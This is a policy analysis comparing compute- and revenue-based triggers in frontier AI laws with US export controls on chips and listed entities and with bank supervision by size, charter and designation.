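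None of the three triggers applies to the nonprofit, because of its size and its smaller model. If it offered the model in Europe, the EU presumption would apply and it would have to notify the Commission. No answer in either row would change if the nonprofit became a listed company or the PBC became a charity with the same accounts.

A small firm that modifies another company's model is harder to regulate. SB 53 and RAISE define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute, so adding a little training to another company's model isn't enough. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the same of companies that only host others' models or build applications on them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies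 a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less. If the original developer crossed the threshold, it had to publish a report before releasing the weights, but nobody has to assess the altered version.

### How many models will pass the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this growth in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the world's total AI computing would grow about fourfold a year, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

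| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In April 2025, the research group Epoch AI counted about 30 public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute and two trained with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning checked their forecasting method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This check provides only limited support because they built the forecast using data from those same years. Their source also leaves out less notable models, so their median forecasts may be somewhat low.

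These are counts of models, and the number of regulated companies should grow more slowly because one developer can release several models. Some of the models will also never be on sale in Europe. Still, the EU threshold is becoming a poor way to identify frontier models. The median forecast is that by the end of 2028, three models will have been trained with more than 10^28 FLOP, which is 1,000 times the EU threshold.

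Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. This threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Whether it would be better depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the concern is help with bioweapons, a model that was dangerous in 2026 remains dangerous after someone trains a larger one in 2028.

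### Revenue or a moving definition

The main argument for a revenue threshold is the cost of compliance. Writing a framework and hiring auditors costs much the same whether a company has 50 employees or 50,000, and a start-up may have to take the money from research. Investors in start-ups, who stand to gain from the exemption, have pressed this argument. But California's legislature gives a similar reason in SB 53, which is meant to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is also easy to check, and a company knows on January 1 whether it passed the threshold the year before.

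Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but not to what its models can do. SB 53 itself acknowledges that smaller companies' models may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Maldonado's proposed definition, based on capability and regularly updated, would address the danger more directly, but developers might not know whether the law applied to them until someone had tested the finished model.

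California takes a cautious approach to updating its definition. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Any revision needs a new statute because the department can only recommend, whereas the European Commission has much more freedom to act.

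A small company has a good case for less paperwork and a cheaper audit, but a much weaker case for being exempt from penalties when it conceals a dangerous incident, since reporting an incident takes little effort and the harm doesn't depend on the company's sales. California, New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold for both kinds of rule.

### Federal proposals

Congress is considering whether to replace these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison with the state laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that the draft borrowed most of their structure, including the 10^26 threshold and the definition of a large frontier developer. Licensed private auditors would check large developers every six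 months. The draft omitted the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require.

The draft added a revenue test for the lower tier, so a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to be a frontier developer at all. The private lab in the table would then have no duties under these provisions, not even to report incidents. For three years, the draft would also have blocked state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, probably including the three described here. Its exception for state laws on the sale and use of AI would make little difference to the lab, which sells nothing.

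In July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. It moves towards Ball's approach. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers, "large" and "very large", depend on AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates' spending. Representative Scott Franklin defended this choice by saying that it would focus the rules on a handful of companies and spare start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

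*HR9925*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, puts the threshold for the "large" tier at $1 billion in AI spending, the same amount over the same period as in Ball's draft, plus more than $50 million in revenue. If that is right, the private lab would be a frontier developer, but its low revenue would keep it out of the "large" tier however much it spent. The listed conglomerate, which the annual spending trigger did not cover, would qualify after spending $600 million a year for two years.

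*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines AI spending broadly and includes money for security and evaluation. A company just below a spending threshold could therefore cross it by doing more safety testing, though this hardly matters for developers that spend tens of billions. The spending tiers apply only to companies that have also passed the compute threshold, so the broad definition won't bring in a carmaker with a large self-driving budget. It also won't bring in a big AI spender whose runs all stay below 10^26 operations.

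US HB9925 went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The White House has set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing models without a statute. Under a June 2026 executive order, some frontier developers share models with the government before release so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Developers can decline to take part regardless of their models' capabilities.

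Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. This wait would need a capability-based trigger, because a company's revenue or research budget doesn't measure whether a model is much stronger than the last one.

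## Export controls on items and on named organisations

American export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, already combine a capability-based system with an entity-based one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Exporters must check what they are selling against one list and who is buying against several others. Companies have worked around both kinds of list for years, so the weaknesses of each approach are easier to see here than in AI laws that are only now taking effect.

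### The Commerce Control List and the Entity List

The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical properties. Each entry gives the parameters that bring an item under control and the reasons for controlling it, which determine the countries that require a licence. The entry for advanced chips, 3A090, relies on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

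TPP measures a chip's speed, unlike training compute, which is a total number of operations. Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

The Entity List names organisations. To add one, officials need specific facts that give them reasonable cause to believe it has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. The list began in 1997 as a tool against nuclear proliferation and now covers a much wider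 range of concerns.

BIS has also kept a Military End-User List since December 2020. An exporter that knows its customer meets the definition of a military end user needs a licence for certain items, even if the customer is not listed.

None of these rules depends on an organisation's legal form. Crosignani, Han and colleagues counted 732 Chinese organisations on the two lists and a milder list of buyers that BIS could not verify (*Securing Technological Leadership*, 2024). Of these organisations, 497 were corporations and 235 were universities and other institutions.

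### A licence decision under each system

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company that is not on any of the lists. Nvidia needs a licence because the H200's TPP is about 15,800, far above the 4,800 that brings a data-centre chip under the strictest controls. Until January 2026, BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips, including the H200, that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

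Nvidia must then certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and that it will ship no more than half as many H200s to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, or a sample from each batch, before export. The buyer needs procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use, and Nvidia must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Officials can refuse the licence even if all these conditions are met.

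Ownership matters even in this item-based decision. If the cloud company ordered the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS would presume denial because the subsidiary's parent is headquartered in China.

Suppose an American company wants to sell a workbench to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Workbenches aren't on the Commerce Control List, and most Chinese factories could buy one without a licence. But BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, citing its ties to China's military industry. SMIC's entry covers everything subject to American export rules, so the seller has to apply for a licence.

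BIS requires a licence because of who the buyer is, but decides how strictly to review the application based on the item. It presumes denial for items needed only to make the most advanced chips, those of 10 nanometres or below. It considers everything else case by case, so an application to export a workbench has a reasonable chance of approval.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The first chip limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it offered them the H800, a version of its newer H100 with a slower link.

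BIS removed the link-speed condition in October 2023, which brought both chips under the controls. It also set lower TPP limits for chips with more performance per square millimetre of silicon. For a chip of the H100's size, the effective limit became 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 limits | Licence for China under 2023 limits |
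| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Required | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Required | Required |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not required | Not required |

All of this was legal, and Chinese developers made good use of the chips. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on H800s. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) describe how the Chinese internet company Tencent used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model. They argue that better software and modelling techniques, which get more out of weaker chips, have eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States.

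The 2023 limits still had some effect, because they reduced the performance they measured. The H20 does only about 15 percent as much arithmetic per second as the H100, so a developer would need many more H20s for a large training run. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth, which often determines how quickly a chip can generate a model's answers. It therefore remained very useful for inference, just as reasoning models were making inference more important.

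In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, and in July it said it would grant such licences. The January 2026 rule made chips with more than six times the H20's TPP eligible for approval. The government fitted the rule's TPP limit of 21,000 to an existing product, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia had earlier designed its products to fit the limit then in force.

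### Subsidiaries and new companies

For most of its history, the Entity List covered a named company and its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. A branch in another city was covered even if it used a different name, because it was part of the same company. A separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying until BIS added it to the list.

Naming organisations made a lot of work for BIS in the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS named Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019, another 46 in August 2019 and 38 more in August 2020. Crosignani and colleagues report that additions continued until April 2022.

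A new company can be harder to find than an existing subsidiary. BIS put Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, on the Entity List in June 2019. Former Sugon executives then set up Nettrix, which became a large producer of AI servers and bought American chips. BIS didn't add Nettrix until March 2025.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

BIS tried to solve the subsidiary problem with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which parties on the list owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. It did the same for the Military End-User List and for some people and companies under financial sanctions. The Treasury had long used the same percentage for its own sanctions, so many exporters already knew how to check for it.

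The rule adds together the stakes of listed owners. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Companies A and B are both on the Entity List and own 35 and 15 percent of Company C. Their stakes total 50 percent, so C faces the stricter of its two owners' restrictions. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D as well. A and B would have only a 25 percent economic interest in D, but the test applies to each link in the chain separately and doesn't multiply the percentages.

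Exporters would be liable for mistakes even if they had acted in good faith. An exporter that knew a customer had an owner on the list, but not how much that owner held, would have to determine the size of the stake, obtain a licence or find an exception before shipping. Minority stakes and shared directors didn't trigger the restrictions, but BIS told exporters to treat them as warning signs.

Kharon, a company that sells ownership data to exporters, had estimated that a rule of this kind would immediately cover thousands of subsidiaries, few of them on any government list. BIS expected only about 170 more licence applications a year from the Entity List change. Perhaps few of the subsidiaries buy American goods, or BIS expected most exporters to stop selling to them rather than apply for a licence.

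The rule might not have covered Nettrix. If former executives own a new company themselves, the old company may have no stake in it, however closely the two cooperate. BIS would still have to investigate the new company and add it to the list by name. A test based on votes or board appointments, like the one in Ball's draft for AI developers, can therefore cover companies that a 50 percent ownership test misses.

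The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the government suspended it on November 10, 2025, as a result of trade negotiations with China. The "legally distinct" test returned during the suspension, according to LexBlog. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it through January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of December 2026, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is therefore free of that company's restrictions unless BIS has named the subsidiary too.

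### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined technical thresholds with vetting of companies and countries. It was the first American export control specifically on model weights, another name for a model's parameters. The rule would have required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, as well as unpublished models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign government could download something better.

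The rule also extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with terms that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies would have had almost unrestricted access. Most other countries would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027. Countries under an American arms embargo would still have faced a presumption of denial.

A company could get better terms than its location allowed by accepting security requirements and becoming a "validated end user". An approved company headquartered in the United States or an allied country could build data centres in many of the capped countries without using up those countries' allowances, provided it kept no more than 7 percent of its AI computing in any one of them. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the aim as giving access to organisations and destinations willing to take certain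 safety and security measures.

This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of trigger. It used a technical threshold to identify which chips and models deserved attention, and vetting to determine how much freedom each recipient should have. Vetting companies by where they are headquartered is crude, but they could earn better treatment by meeting the security requirements.

The AI Diffusion Rule was complicated, and American chipmakers and several allied governments objected to it. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the duties would have begun, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes a BIS statement calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS formally rescinded the rule 18 months later, in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*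 (2026) reports that the rescission removed the entry for model weights. A developer can now train a model with 10^27 operations and move the unpublished weights to a data centre abroad without a licence under that entry, although restrictions on particular recipients can still apply.

### What governs advanced chips now

The rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule also dealt with a gap in the chip controls. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a foreign data centre. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), McQue reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore,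 sold such access to Chinese companies.

Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is. It also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had them when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, is exempt.

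Twelve million TPP is roughly 760 H200s. Running continuously on 16-bit numbers, they would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. The threshold is well below what a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers" that operate as one, but a company could try to rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected data centres.

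The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

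A chip's technical performance determines whether the rules apply, and the buyer's location and parent company largely determine how they apply. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule therefore matters less for advanced chips than for goods below the technical limits. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, needs a licence for an H200 because its parent is based in China, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List.

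The parent-company test doesn't distinguish between types of Chinese developer. DeepSeek, a private lab in which the state has a small stake, gets the same treatment as a developer that the Chinese government owns outright.

### Evidence on access, evasion and substitution

Putting a company on the Entity List cuts it off from American suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues compared American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had named with similar exporters in the same industries. The affected suppliers dropped the named customers. Their terminations with Chinese customers that BIS had not named also rose by 50 to 75 percent, and their new relationships with Chinese customers fell by 60 to 68 percent. The suppliers may have feared that other customers would resell the goods to a named company, or that BIS would name those customers next.

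This caution probably prevents some evasion through subsidiaries, but suppliers also lose legitimate business. Their share prices fell about 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion. They didn't find replacement customers at home or in allied countries over the next three years.

The named companies were more successful at finding replacements. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and the revenues of their existing non-American suppliers rose. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. Chinese companies under American restrictions bought more of its machines for several years, until the Dutch government restricted the exports under American pressure.

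Substitution did not fully offset the effects of export controls. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial data on public and private Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024. It estimates that being on the Entity List reduced a company's revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on its solvency.

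Albertson and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies had few ways around the restrictions. The data can't really establish that because, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show whether a company created related companies to continue its work. If Sugon's customers moved to Nettrix, Sugon's revenue would fall even though the same people were selling similar servers. Some of the 58 percent could be business that moved to another company.

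Studies of how being on the Entity List affects innovation have had mixed results. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that companies on the list filed more patents and invested more in research, especially where competition was strong. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), which compared companies on the list with similar ones off it from 2015 to 2022, found no clear effect on research spending. Being on the list gives a company a reason to develop its own technology, but the company can also lose American research partners and the money for the work.

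There is less evidence on item-based controls. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched controlled products to detailed trade categories and found no sign that the controls had the expected effect on American exports to China between 2017 and 2021. That period ended before the chip limits of October 2022, so the finding is weak evidence about their effect.

Both kinds of control can also make companies more secretive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to Entity List additions, and that in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking. Owners using smuggled chips had even more reason for secrecy. AI laws based on dangerous properties create a similar incentive to conceal information.

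### Ownership tests and technical limits compared

An ownership test can deal with conduct unrelated to a product's performance. BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, on the Entity List in October 2018, two days before American prosecutors announced charges that it had stolen trade secrets from Micron, an American rival. A limit on chip speed would not have addressed theft. Redesigning a product doesn't help a listed buyer either, because the list's restrictions can cover everything, including workbenches.

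Technical limits work better than lists of named organisations when the buyer's identity is unclear. A company that opened last week has no record for BIS to investigate, and its owners may be impossible to trace, but an H200 has the same TPP whoever orders it, and a laboratory can test that figure. With technical limits, the government also doesn't have to judge thousands of buyers individually. Their main weakness is that designers know exactly how good a product can be before it needs a licence.

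New companies set up to escape the rules would be less of a problem for a regulator of frontier AI developers than they are for BIS, which must watch a very large number of foreign buyers, many in countries that won't help it investigate. A frontier developer would still have to move its staff and billions of dollars' worth of computing to the new company. Redesign is the more serious problem for AI laws, because developers can adjust their training methods much as Nvidia adjusted its chips.

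Export controls offer much less support for treating developers differently based on their legal form. Their ownership tests are meant to show whether goods will reach a foreign adversary or a company with a record of harmful conduct. These tests work because a subsidiary can pass a chip to its parent, which is equally true whether the parent is a charity or a listed company.

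## Banking supervision by firm and by activity

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite American financial rules as a precedent for regulating companies by size. Financial regulators have spent years on the related question of whether to regulate firms or their activities. Economists have worked out fairly precisely which dangers each approach can handle. The United States has also tried naming individual firms as threats to the financial system, with discouraging results.

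### One activity or a combination

In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) of the Bank for International Settlements call a rule activity-based if it constrains one activity on its own, and entity-based if it constrains a combination of activities within a firm. These definitions concern what a rule constrains, whereas in AI policy "entity-based" usually describes what triggers it. A cap on risky mortgages that applies only to banks has an entity-based trigger, but it would be activity-based under the paper's definitions because it constrains a single activity.

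Take a small invented bank with this balance sheet:

| Assets | $ million | Funding | $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgages | 60 | Deposits | 94 |
| Business loans | 30 | Shareholders' capital | 6 |
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | | |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

A loan-to-value limit is an activity-based rule. If the limit is 80 percent, the bank can lend at most $400,000 against a house worth $500,000, so the house could lose a fifth of its value and still cover the loan. An inspector can check compliance by looking at the loan and the house, without knowing where the bank got the money.

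A capital requirement is entity-based because it compares the bank's funding with its lending:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighting counts safer assets at less than their full value. Suppose mortgages count at 50 percent, business loans at 100 percent, and the cash and bonds at zero. The bank's risk-weighted assets are then 30 + 30 + 0, or $60 million, and its capital ratio is 6 ÷ 60, or 10 percent, which would meet an 8 percent minimum.

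If the bank borrows $2 million and pays it out to shareholders, its capital falls to $4 million and its ratio to 6.7 percent. The bank then breaks the capital requirement, although every mortgage still meets the loan-to-value limit. Conversely, a bank that lends $475,000 against the $500,000 house breaks the loan-to-value limit no matter how much capital it has.

Borio and colleagues choose between activity-based and entity-based rules based on where a crisis would start. Activity-based rules, such as technical standards for payment systems, work better if an activity could break down even when the firms performing it are sound, and if regulators can make it safer without considering what else those firms do. Entity-based rules work better if a firm's failure would cause the activity to fail too. This is usually the case for banks, because they make long-term loans with money that depositors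 can withdraw at any time. Neither the deposits nor the loans would be especially dangerous alone. The two kinds of rule can also reinforce each other, as loan-to-value limits and capital requirements do.

Borio and colleagues find that neither firm-based nor activity-based rules guarantee equal terms for competitors. Many people expect activity-based rules to do so, an idea behind the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". But a rule meant to protect the whole financial system should be stricter for firms whose problems would do the most damage. A company that handles half of a country's payments, for example, should meet a higher technical standard than one that handles 1 percent, even though both perform the same activity.

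They apply this reasoning to large technology companies that have moved into finance. Activity-based rules would be a natural start, but regulators would also need entity-based rules because these companies combine so many services. *Fintech regulation* (2021), another paper from the same institution, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends entity-based rules on competition and on keeping services running.

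### Stricter rules for larger banks

The US Federal Reserve supervises banks in four groups: community banks, regional banks with less than $100 billion in assets, large banks, and global systemically important banks. Rules from 2019 further divide the banks above $100 billion, with tougher requirements starting at $250 billion and $700 billion. Other risk factors, such as heavy use of short-term funding, can also move a bank up a category.

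Size is an imperfect guide to how much harm a bank's failure would do. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, which put it in the least strict supervisory category for banks with more than $100 billion. The government still guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared the failure would spread to other banks.

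Regulators use a broader measure for the largest banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and finance ministries, publishes an annual list of global systemically important banks. According to 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), each bank gets a score based on 13 indicators of its size, complexity, cross-border business, connections to other institutions, and how hard it would be to replace. The score determines which of five groups the bank is in, and banks in higher groups need more capital. A bank in the second group needs extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or $15 billion if those assets are $1 trillion.

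The November 2026 list has 29 banks. The second group includes Goldman Sachs, which is an ordinary listed company; Crédit Agricole, which French cooperative banks control; and Agricultural Bank of China, which is state-owned. All three have the same international surcharge despite their different owners, because the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do.

National regulators can set higher surcharges than the international method does. Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring*, reported that JPMorgan's American surcharge was double its international one. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, found that six American banks now have higher surcharges at home than under the international method.

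Changes to a formula like this can help one bank at another's expense. Part of the American score divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, so a given amount of funding counts for less at a bank with a large loan book. The Federal Reserve has proposed removing that division. According to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026), JPMorgan and Bank of America, which have very large loan books, objected, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed the change.

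Fixed thresholds also go out of date in banking, though much more slowly than in AI law. A bank that grows 5 percent a year takes about 14 years to double in size. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported, the largest AI training runs doubled in size every six months. Banks still want relief, and the Federal Reserve is considering adjusting its dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

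### Charters and legal form

American banking also has form-based rules, which depend on a lender's charter, its legal licence to operate. A credit union is a nonprofit cooperative that belongs to its customers. It pays no federal income tax, but Congress restricts who can join and limits most credit unions' business lending to about 12 percent of their assets. Because a credit union can't sell shares to investors, it must build capital mainly by keeping its profits. A separate federal agency supervises it, whatever its size.

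An industrial loan company is a bank that a commercial company can own without coming under the Federal Reserve's supervision. BMW and Toyota both own one. Walmart applied for one in 2005 and withdrew two years later after strong opposition. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises the bank itself, but nobody supervises the whole corporate group the way the Federal Reserve supervises the owner of an ordinary bank.

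These differences reflect how each kind of lender raises money and what Congress was willing to grant it. They don't rest on a finding that cooperatives take less risk, so they provide little support for giving nonprofit AI developers lighter safety rules. A nonprofit can't sell shares either, but the main AI laws don't require developers to hold capital. Industrial loan companies also show that a special charter can attract companies that want to avoid supervision.

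### The four companies outside banking

The 2008 financial crisis showed that companies other than banks could endanger the financial system. Two years later, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of the main American financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. FSOC can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress, or its size, connections or mix of activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote, including the Treasury secretary's.

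Designation is thus a by-name rule. FSOC has used it on four companies.

| Company | Main business | Designated | How designation ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIG | Insurance | 2013 | FSOC removed it in 2017 |
| GE Capital | Lending | 2013 | FSOC removed it in 2016 |
| Prudential | Life insurance | 2013 | FSOC removed it in 2018 |
| MetLife | Life insurance | 2014 | A court overturned it in 2016 |

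GE Capital got off the list by selling most of its lending business. MetLife sued, and a federal judge ruled that FSOC should have assessed how likely the company was to fall into financial distress and what designation would cost it. The government later dropped its appeal. By October 2018 no company was left on the list.

FSOC made these objections part of its own procedure in 2019. Its new guidance required it to address risky activities first, usually by working with existing regulators, and to consider designating a company only if that failed. Before designating a company, it also had to estimate the company's likelihood of financial distress and show that the benefits of designation justified the costs. In November 2023, under President Biden, FSOC dropped all three conditions.

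The easier procedure didn't lead to any designations. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, found that FSOC didn't select any company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. FSOC's designations committee never met in that time, although its charter required quarterly meetings. Other committees continued to monitor risks, and the member agencies told the auditors that FSOC could still do its job.

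On March 25, 2026, FSOC voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, would restore the three conditions and reserve designation for threats that could do "severe damage" to the economy. The 2023 standard was substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity. FSOC would also tell a company under review how it could reduce the threat, and would generally expect the company or its regulators to fix the problem within 180 days.

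FSOC had not published a final version of the proposal by early December, so the 2023 guidance remains in place. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reports that FSOC discussed the public comments on July 15 and planned to continue working on the guidance.

### The dispute over designation

Soon after the last company left the list, the law professors Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz defended designation in *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They argue that a company's risk depends on how its activities interact and how well it manages them. Their main example is AIG. The insurer had sold credit default swaps, contracts that protected investors against losses on mortgage-linked securities. It also lent out securities it owned in return for cash. As the swaps lost value, the borrowers of its securities panicked and ended the loans, so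 AIG had to return their cash when it was already under financial strain. A regulator looking at either business alone could have missed this interaction.

Kress and colleagues add that activity-based rules cover only activities that regulators already know about, whereas examiners inside a company can notice new ones. Designation also gives companies a reason to become safer, since they can escape it by shedding risk. GE Capital escaped it this way, but selling a loan business transfers its risks to the buyers, so the financial system is safer only if they can bear the losses better than the seller.

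FSOC argues for putting activities first partly on competitive grounds, because designating one insurer raises its costs while its rivals carry on with the same business. Existing regulators also tend to know more about the companies and products, and can apply a new rule to an entire industry. Designation also has costs for the wider economy, including more expensive credit, which FSOC wants to weigh before acting.

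The competition argument is the weakest of these, because a company whose failure would do far more damage than its rivals' should have to meet stricter rules. The argument about expertise is better, because supervising an entire company helps only if the supervisor understands its businesses. AIG's case supports it to some extent. A federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, already supervised the whole group and failed to stop the build-up of risk.

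FSOC and its critics also use "activities-based" more loosely than Borio and colleagues do, to include rules for a whole industry, such as those for money market funds. Some of these rules require each fund to hold enough assets it can sell quickly. Borio and colleagues would call them entity-based because they depend on how the fund's assets compare with what investors can withdraw. An industry-wide rule can therefore deal with some dangerous combinations without naming any company, if regulators know which combinations to look for.

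They didn't know this about AIG. An activities-first FSOC would also have limited power to act on what it learned, because it can usually only recommend that another agency write a rule, and the agency can refuse. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), three advocacy groups oppose the proposal because it would make companies that threaten financial stability harder to designate. FSOC hasn't designated a company since 2014, so the change may have little practical effect unless a future Treasury secretary wants to revive the power.

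### Banks and AI developers compared

Capital requirements, the central tool of bank regulation, have no close equivalent in AI safety. A bank does the most harm to others when it fails, and capital makes failure less likely by absorbing losses. An AI developer could cause a catastrophe while it is profitable. More capital might help it compensate the victims, but wouldn't prevent someone from using its model to build a weapon.

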